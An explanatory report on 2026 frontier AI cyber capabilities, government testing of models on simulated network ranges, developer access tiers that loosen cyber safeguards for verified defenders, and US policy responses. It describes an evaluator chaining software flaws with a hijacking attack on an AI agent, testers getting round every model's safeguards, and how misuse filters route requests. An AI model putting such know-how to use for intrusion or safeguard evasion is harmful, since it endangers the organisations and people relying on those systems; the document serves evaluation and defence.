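# How frontier AI developers shape government cybersecurity policy, and whether access to cyber-capable models should be restricted

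## What can the new AI models do in cybersecurity, and why does that concern governments?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, and people use them mostly for ordinary work such as writing, programming and research. During 2026 the strongest of these models also became able to find security flaws in software, turn them into working attacks, and take over a simulated company network without human help. A cyber-capable model is one that can do such things largely by itself.

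Two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have responded by releasing some models, or versions with fewer safeguards, only to approved users. People disagree about whether this is a sound way to govern the technology, partly because they disagree about how much the models can really do.

### From flaw to repair

Suppose a company sells payroll software to several thousand employers. Staff log in to read their payslips, and each payslip's web address contains a number. The software checks that a visitor has logged in, but the programmers forgot to make it check that the payslip belongs to that visitor. Anyone with an account can change the number and read a colleague's payslip.

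That mistake is a vulnerability, a software flaw that weakens security. While the company doesn't know about it, the flaw is also called a zero-day, because the company has had zero days to fix it. An exploit is a working way to abuse the flaw, which here could be a short script that tries every payslip number and saves what comes back.

Suppose an outside researcher notices the problem. Under the practice of coordinated disclosure, she tells the company privately and they agree on a date for making the flaw public. The company uses the time to write a patch, a change to the software that adds the missing check. On the agreed date it releases the patch with a notice explaining the flaw, and each employer then has to install the patch. Until an employer does, it stays exposed, and it may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to work out where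 the flaw was. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence, found in an assessment looking ahead to 2027 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days. It expected AI to shorten it further.

The payslip flaw is unusually easy to abuse. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is often much harder. In July 2025, for example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two vulnerabilities and at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. The team then combined them with a hijacking attack, which feeds an AI agent hostile instructions, and the full chain worked about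 half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonate the user on other websites.

### Why attackers and defenders need the same skill

Attackers and defenders do much the same work until they have a working exploit. Both search software for flaws, such as a missing check. Defenders often need the exploit too, to show that the flaw is serious and to confirm that the patch stops it. Specialists call such skills dual-use. This is awkward for AI developers because a request to find flaws in payroll software looks the same whether an attacker or a defender makes it, and a model that refuses all such requests is of little use to a company that wants to fix its product.

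Frontier models can help defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests these models, worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on guidance for defenders, and AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists hardening systems among the main applications. In an exercise published in July 2026, AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud systems for configuration mistakes, found some, and improved its security. The methods that took more human effort gave more conclusive findings, so the models did not replace the engineers.

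Even so, attackers and defenders do not gain equally from the same tool. An attacker needs only one unpatched flaw in one system, while defenders have to find the flaws, write the patches and get thousands of organisations to install them. In *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, published in May 2026, the NCSC told organisations to get ready for a wave of patches covering decades of neglected problems. In an earlier assessment, it saw only a remote chance that everyone would have access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and predicted a divide between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't.

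### The tests of spring 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Earlier frontier models could spot vulnerabilities in code, but New Zealand's NCSC explained that turning one into a working exploit was not automated. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview could both find zero-days and turn them into working exploits. AISI's independent tests matter so much in the policy debate because Anthropic was describing its own product.

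AISI uses two kinds of test. The first consists of narrow tasks, many of them "capture the flag" challenges in which the model must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. AISI grades these tasks from "technical non-expert", the level of a data analyst with limited security knowledge, up to "expert", which typically requires deep security knowledge. Models have improved quickly on them. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a release from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, reports that success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. No model completed an expert task until 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* later reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks.

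Narrow tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. To test whether models can carry out such a chain, AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack safely. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic also developed.

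It is tempting to read 22 out of 32 as two-thirds of an attack, but the steps are not equal units of work. TechInformed made this point in its account of a later test by AISI and CAISI on the same range: the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. (In that test Kimi K3, an open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download and run, reached step 17 on average.)

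The range used in the April test had no defenders and little defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control systems, though it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part.

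AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview that overcame that failure. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version had finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. A model can therefore become noticeably more dangerous, or more useful, while keeping the same name.

By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had caught up. AISI described it as the second model to solve one of its ranges from end to end, and it completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. On expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 reportedly scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Mythos figure is several points below the 73% from April, so the comparison supports only rough parity. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks GPT-5.5 caught up because attack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product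 of general improvement in areas such as programming and autonomy. If so, a developer trying only to build a better programming assistant may also produce a cyber-capable model.

AISI has also estimated how fast models are improving. It estimates how long each narrow task would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both far exceeded the trend.

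These doubling times are rough estimates. Only six of the tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and AISI has few measurements of how long people take on those. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight cap on how much text it could process, so the tasks were too short to measure the limit of its ability.

### The Zero Energy range

AISI responded by building harder ranges. The hardest, "Zero Energy", took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had both solved it.

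Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture. The network has three separately administered parts (corporate, management, and research and development), with encrypted or signed internal traffic, automated protection on individual machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Unlike the earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted attack path. Each model started on a machine with network access but no login details, and had to recover the scrambled form of the chief administrator's password for the research part of the network.

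GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed; an unrelated technical fault cut a twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

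The models' methods surprised AISI as much as their scores did. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and operating system internals. AISI had not seen this behavior in any earlier range.

Several features of the test made the models' task easier than a real attack would be:

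- The models ran without their cyber safeguards, the training, filters and monitoring that make a public version refuse or block risky requests.
- Nobody was defending the network. It had automated protection, but no security team watching for intruders and no human or AI response to an attack.
- AISI had turned off one group of Windows protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
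- A configuration mistake let the models reach internal systems directly, when AISI had meant them to break in from outside first.

The last of these caveats narrows the result most. Zero Energy turned out to measure what a model can do once it is already partly inside a network, and AISI plans a new version that tests both starting positions. Because safeguards were missing, the result shows what the model is capable of, but little about what an ordinary customer could get it to do. It applies more directly to anyone who holds a version with fewer safeguards, including the developer's employees, approved outside users, or a thief. Safeguards do not guarantee that other users will be unable to misuse a model. According to DSIT's 2025 release, AISI had got round the protections of every system it tested, although doing so had become much slower.

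The result may also understate the models' abilities. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and said a larger computing budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve performance. The simulated network was small and had none of the old equipment or forgotten accounts common in real ones. Infosecurity Magazine noted that it may be more secure than many live business networks.

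Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British business networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds. But he cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He advised organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

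Tests on real software and hardware gave similar results, but showed a clearer upper limit. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded 63% of the time on the easiest group of challenges, compared with 14% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hard group, the rate rose from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category, "Elite".

### What governments worry about, and which agencies deal with it

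Governments run large, old computer systems and are responsible for hospitals, power grids and transport that depend on many more. By December 2026, separate AI-assisted attacks had recently targeted the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, The Jakarta Post reported. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told reporters that there had been more cyber attacks in November than in the six months before, according to LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*. His figure covered cyber attacks in general, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributed.

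Several US government bodies share responsibility for cybersecurity. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls on commercial technology. The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign electronic intelligence and sets security rules for classified and military networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect civilian government systems and critical infrastructure such as power and water. The National Cyber Director heads a White House office that advises the president on cyber policy, and the Treasury leads on security for banks and the rest of the financial sector.

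In a joint statement on 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, meaning the mathematical methods that keep data and communications secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but that the NSA urged those who run the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* noted that the statement did not name the affected systems. The agencies also predicted in the statement that criminals and foreign adversaries would eventually have similar AI capabilities.

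Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They had then told the US government and consulted it closely on what to publish and when.

The companies say they behaved responsibly, and nothing in the agencies' statement contradicts them. Still, it is awkward for a government that its officials learned of a weakness in the country's cryptography from the two private firms that found it. The developer knows what a new model can do before any government does, and it controls who may use it. CAISI and AISI do test some models before release, but OpenAI describes its agreements with both as voluntary. Anthropic itself selected the outside organisations that were first offered Mythos Preview in April, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

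## How do developers decide who may use their most capable models?

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview itself, but by December 2026 an independent security researcher with a paid account and a passport could apply for access to one of that model's successors. OpenAI instead began with identity checks for thousands of people, and later required stricter checks for its strongest models. The two companies' programmes have become more alike since the spring, but they still admit different users on different terms.

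All of these programmes adjust a model's two cyber safeguards. The model is trained to refuse some requests, and separate programs called classifiers check exchanges for signs of misuse and can block them. Ordinary customers get both safeguards at full strength, but developers loosen one or both for approved users, usually in return for permission to keep records of their work.

### Project Glasswing

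Anthropic built its first programme around organisations whose software many others depend on. Its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), named eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Open-source maintainers could apply through a separate scheme.

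Partners could use Mythos Preview to search their own code and open-source code for flaws, test compiled programs without seeing the source, and run penetration tests (authorised attacks meant to reveal weaknesses). Anthropic pledged up to $100 million of free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

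On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing's original 50 or so. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), new members qualified only if a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare and communications organisations, and many were suppliers whose code other organisations run. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model.

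This test makes sense because when a supplier repairs a widely used product, everyone who installs the repair benefits, so a few members can protect many people. But it excludes nearly every organisation that only uses software, including most hospitals and town councils. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

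### One model under two names

Anthropic also said on 2 June that releasing Mythos-level capabilities to everyone would require safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built. One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, but withheld the capabilities that worried it most. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), guardrails kept Fable 5 from answering certain queries about cybersecurity and biology, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead.

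Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 alongside Claude Fable 5. The two are the same model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards lifted. It went first to members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic by then ran with the US government, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

According to SC Media, the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 work in two stages. The first checks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. A separate classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. Suppose a customer asks Fable 5 to turn a flaw in payroll software into a working exploit. If both stages treat the request as misuse, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. A Mythos 5 user with the safeguards lifted would get an answer from the stronger model.

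Anthropic has kept the pairing through later versions. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also share one underlying model, and Mythos 5.2 costs $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the Mythos Preview price. Because anyone can use the same model through Fable, restricting Mythos is only as effective as Fable's filter. In its safety document for Fable 5, Anthropic described that filter as extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

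The US government also has a say in who gets Mythos. In June it briefly forced Anthropic to suspend both models. Mythos 5 returned first to approved American organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (2026).

### The Cyber Verification Program

While Glasswing served a small group, Anthropic also ran the original Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work its ordinary models kept blocking. The program had a single level of access. SecurityWeek reported that in July, for instance, Claude Opus 5 would help any customer search source code for flaws but would not write exploits or run penetration tests. Verified members could get a version with looser restrictions.

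On 6 October Anthropic merged the two schemes. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported that the new Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, all of which include Mythos as well as the Opus and Sonnet models. Which requests are allowed now depends more on a member's tier than on which model they use.

The lowest tier, Defense Access, covers work such as investigating break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected vulnerability is real. Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the checks. An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and describes its security work. It attests that it uses multi-factor authentication (a login that needs more than a password) and that, at least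 every seven days, it replaces the keys its programs use to reach the model. From 15 December Anthropic requires a phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to answer applicants within two days.

Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development for red teams, which are groups of testers who imitate attackers. Only organisations can apply, and each may approve up to 75 users. Applicants must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. An in-house team must name its leader, confirm that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance, and supply evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report. A testing firm can instead show an industry accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. Anthropic aims to decide within two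 weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews.

Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and a limit of 25 users per organisation. It is for teams authorised to attack systems such as power grids, flight software and the networks that move money between banks. Applicants must list what they cannot do in the Red Team tier, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant.

Existing Glasswing members moved into this top tier without new approval for the models they already used. Anthropic had chosen them because so many people depend on their code. It now tells new applicants that running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify them for Specialized Access, and that Defense Access suits most such operators. A similar organisation applying today might not get the access that early members have kept.

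Several rules apply in every tier. Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. It keeps members' data to look for misuse, and the default period for Mythos models is 30 days. By default, people review what the automated checks flag. Some customers with an existing exemption can still use the programme without having their data kept. If Anthropic sees activity that breaks its policies, it can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion.

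#### How much the tiers change

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark of multi-stage cyber operations. The model made five attempts at each of ten challenges under each set of safeguards. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards for users outside the programme blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 of the 50 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

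That is a success rate of 68%. With no safeguards, the model scored 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). Red Team members still face automatic blocks on actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems, but those blocks made no difference on this benchmark. So once Anthropic has admitted a red team, it relies mostly on its vetting and on monitoring what the team does. The monitoring matters because Anthropic cannot easily verify some of what it asks for, such as a promise that the team has permission for every test.

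The benchmark is less informative about Defense Access. It consists of attacks, which Defense Access is meant to hinder, so it doesn't measure how often the safeguards interrupt honest defensive work. Anthropic warns members of every tier that such interruptions will sometimes happen.

#### Whom Anthropic turns away

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the company's grounds for refusing an applicant: the nature of the organisation's work, whether Anthropic could confirm its identity, and the legal environment it operates in, including the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access. Anthropic also said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

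Despite this caution, government security teams and red teams can both apply for access. On 30 November, Anthropic made Mythos 5.2 available to verified US public-sector teams through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work. Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) notes that approved customers can use Mythos there on work covered by ITAR, the US rules on arms exports. They must meet eligibility conditions beyond the usual verification, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026).

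Anthropic's head of public sector, Teresa Carlson, has defended this gradual approach. She said at a conference that some organisations are "not yet prepared to have the full capabilities" (FedScoop, *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*).

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The higher tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model adapted for defensive tasks such as working out what a compiled program does, though TechInformed reported that OpenAI at first limited it to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

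OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which introduced an action plan on 29 April, put "democratizing cyber defense" first among its five aims. The plan rejected both unrestricted release and giving the best tools only to a few selected organisations. OpenAI argued that leaving most defenders without good tools was risky because attackers were already using AI to write better phishing messages, scout networks and develop malware.

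In May OpenAI launched Daybreak, a wider cybersecurity initiative with three levels of access. According to CyberScoop, the levels were GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with adjusted safeguards for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the upper two as Daybreak Blue, which it recommends to most defenders, and Daybreak Red, which offers the specialised cyber models, including a new one, GPT-5.6-Cyber.

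The effect of each access level depends on which layer of protection it loosens. As OpenAI described it in August, Blue removed the external screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused many requests because of its training. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test using requests such as chained exploits and ways around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%.

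OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests use different tasks, so their percentages are not comparable, but they show a similar pattern. The first tier of each programme gives users little extra help with attacks. The second tier gives much more, and both companies now ask for much stronger evidence at that tier.

OpenAI has also become stricter about its newest models. In August it described both Blue and Red as open to approved individuals. By late November, according to its guide to the programme, individuals could apply only for Blue, although a few had Red as an exception. Blue members then had looser safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red members had them on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models that solved AISI's Zero Energy range. Red members needed separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's broad access therefore mostly covered models weaker than its strongest, though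 it was working on extending the looser version of GPT-6 Astra to Blue.

An individual applicant must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and own a hardware security key, a small physical device that proves who is logging in. OpenAI assesses organisations on their security work and the risks involved, and paying for a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. They cannot resell their access or use it to serve customers, who have to go through a separate partner programme. OpenAI's normal data retention still applies to members. Under the April plan, OpenAI must also be able to cut a user's quota, move the user to a lower tier or remove access when it detects abuse.

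By September OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) mentions defence and law enforcement organisations among them. Anthropic was more cautious about this group in its October guidance. In the same announcement, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support, which it wanted defenders to use within six months. It gave priority to essential services with few resources, such as water systems, electricity operators, local governments and community banks. Much of this support consists of OpenAI's own services, so it probably costs the company less than $1 billion.

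### Google's Fairwind Program

Google started its equivalent later. On 21 July Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber for governments and trusted partners. On 2 September Google launched the Fairwind Program with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. According to Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, the program has more than 650 partners and gives priority to governments, critical infrastructure operators and the makers of widely used technology. As with Mythos and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the restricted model has looser cyber safeguards than the public one, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber*.

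Organisations apply to Fairwind through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* explains that Google checks an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. A partner may give access only to its own cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing staff, must track how they use the model, and may not share or sell it. Fairwind is between Glasswing and Daybreak in size and openness. It has several times as many partners as Glasswing had, but its terms provide no way for individuals to apply.

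### The two designs side by side

Glasswing is the clearest example of a company choosing a small group of users, and Daybreak is the clearest example of using identity checks to give access to many. The Cyber Verification Program has elements of both.

| | Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Cyber Verification Program (from October 2026) | Daybreak (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more, mostly chosen by Anthropic | Organisations that apply; individuals in the lowest tier | Organisations that apply; individuals in Blue |
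| Main test | How many people an attack on the organisation's code could harm | Identity, type of security work and security controls | Identity, intended use, risk and benefit to wider security |
| Model | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5 | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet in every tier | General models in Blue; specialised cyber models added in Red |
| Safeguards | Lifted in selected areas for Mythos 5 | Looser in each higher tier | Looser on some models in Blue and on more in Red |
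| Role of the US government | Worked with Anthropic on the programme | Helps review applicants for the top tier | No stated role in approving members |
| Help with costs | Up to $100 million in usage credits | Normal prices | $1 billion in subsidised access and support for priority groups |

### A rural water utility applies

A hypothetical water utility serves 3,000 homes in the rural United States. It has one IT employee, a billing website that a contractor wrote, and pump-control software that it bought from a supplier. The employee wants to find flaws in the website and learn whether an intruder could get from the office network to the pumps.

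The utility almost certainly could not have joined Project Glasswing, since an attack on it could harm only a few thousand people. It might have benefited indirectly if its pump software supplier was a member and found and fixed flaws in that software, but the utility would still have had to install the patch.

Operators of any size, including municipal utilities, can qualify for Defense Access under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, according to NexPanama's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of Anthropic's announcement. A utility employee may not need Defense Access to check the utility's website, because Anthropic's public models already search a customer's own source code for flaws. It would help her confirm that a flaw is real or examine malware found on an office computer. Someone with administrator rights over the utility's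 account would apply by submitting the utility's registration details and an ID, and attesting to its login controls.

Testing the route to the pumps is harder, because penetration testing requires Red Team Access and the utility has no red team. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply. The firm would need its own Red Team approval, then a second approval to serve customers, and the second takes about another week. Its staff would run the model and give the utility a report, but the utility could not prompt the model. Even with both approvals, the firm might be unable to run some tests of the pump controls, because the Red Team tier still restricts work on high-risk safety systems.

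The utility would ask its Google Cloud account team about Fairwind, but with only one IT employee, it would struggle to meet the rule that only internal security staff may use the model. It could instead use CodeMender, Google's code-repair tool, with a publicly available model. Google also funds cyber clinics that give free hands-on help to hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities.

OpenAI has made the most direct offer to water systems, which are among the first groups due to receive its subsidised access. After attacks on American water systems, it offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free usage, along with technical help. A water utility could apply for Daybreak Blue as an organisation. It might also get training through a pilot that OpenAI runs with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares threat information among state and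 local bodies. As with Anthropic, the utility would need the higher tier for a full penetration test.

Many utilities of this size could not run such a model themselves. In its April plan, OpenAI expected to reach them through intermediaries such as managed security providers, which look after other organisations' computers. TechInformed pointed out that this shifts more of the oversight onto the intermediaries. Attackers already abuse the remote-management tools that such providers rely on, and this abuse made up 26% of detected threats in one provider-focused report that TechInformed cited. An attacker who took over a provider's account might gain both a more permissive model and a way into every utility the provider serves.

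## How did these models change United States cybersecurity policy?

In April 2026 American officials responded to Mythos Preview with urgent meetings and voluntary testing agreements. By August they had a presidential order, a clearinghouse for software flaws and a framework for reviewing new models before release. The reviews are still voluntary for developers, and the White House has kept the framework secret.

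### From an emergency meeting to a cancelled signing

Financial officials were among the first to react. When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called leading financial executives to an urgent meeting about what the model could mean for their industry. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, mentions the meeting. Meanwhile, federal agencies were scrambling to get access to Mythos, which CSIS took as a sign that the developers, not the government, were setting the pace of national cybersecurity policy.

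Some officials wanted more government control over AI models. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, suggested licensing them much as the Food and Drug Administration approves new medicines. Such a system would have let the government keep unapproved models off the market. The administration also seemed to be considering requiring developers to share models with the government before general release. The technology industry and other parts of the White House objected to both ideas.

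The government already had a weaker arrangement. By June, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes earlier agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI. Those agreements gave the agency access to major new models before and after release, but they did not provide for telling the public about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

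President Trump planned to sign an executive order on 21 May at a ceremony with chief executives from AI, technology and cybersecurity companies, but cancelled the event at the last minute. He said he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Technology executives had also opposed the draft. On 2 June he signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409.

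People who saw earlier drafts disagree about what changed in the signed order. CSIS compared it with a leaked draft and found them largely similar, except that the government's early access to a model had fallen from 90 days to 30. Bessent told a Senate hearing on 3 June that the only change was a shorter deadline for setting up the clearinghouse, also from 90 days to 30. FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the order "watered-down" and insisted that the draft he had seen went further than voluntary cooperation. The signed order contains both 30-day periods, so it doesn't show which account is right, and the three accounts may describe different drafts. The cut in early access would be the more important change, because it would leave officials much less time to test a model.

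### What the order requires of federal agencies

The order sets most of its deadlines 30 or 60 days after signing:

| Task | Who is responsible | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of classified and military systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of Defense | 2 July |
| Issue directives and guidance to protect civilian federal systems | CISA | 2 July |
| Form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | 2 July |
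| Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | Office of Management and Budget | 2 July |
| Develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Design a voluntary framework for reviewing models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |
| Expand hiring routes for cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* places its firmest duties on the government itself. CISA, for example, must issue Binding Operational Directives, which civilian federal agencies have to follow. It must also help state and local authorities and the operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools, including restricted models where appropriate. The order specifically mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. CISA must therefore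 help utilities like the small water utility in the earlier example, but the utility cannot use the order to compel that help, because the order gives nobody rights they could enforce against the government.

Agencies also have to carry out the order within their existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year.

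Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a related memorandum on AI in national security. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The government therefore wants to use the models it reviews, and early access helps it do both.

### How a review is supposed to work

A review begins when a developer chooses to ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model", the order's term for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a certain threshold. Officials assess the model with the classified test, and the director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Outsiders cannot check whether the test can support a sound threshold.

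If the NSA director designates the model, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days, under conditions that protect the company's secrets. Under the order, the 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe this as a review before public release, which would come later.

Suppose a developer plans to give a new model to 50 infrastructure companies on 1 October and to the public on 1 December. Under the order, the government could have the model from 1 September, a month before the companies. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, the government might not get the model until 1 November, a month after the companies, so officials would be unable to raise problems before the companies started using it.

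Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model two days before its partners received it would still be within the order's terms. The order has no separate rule for a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model directly to the public.

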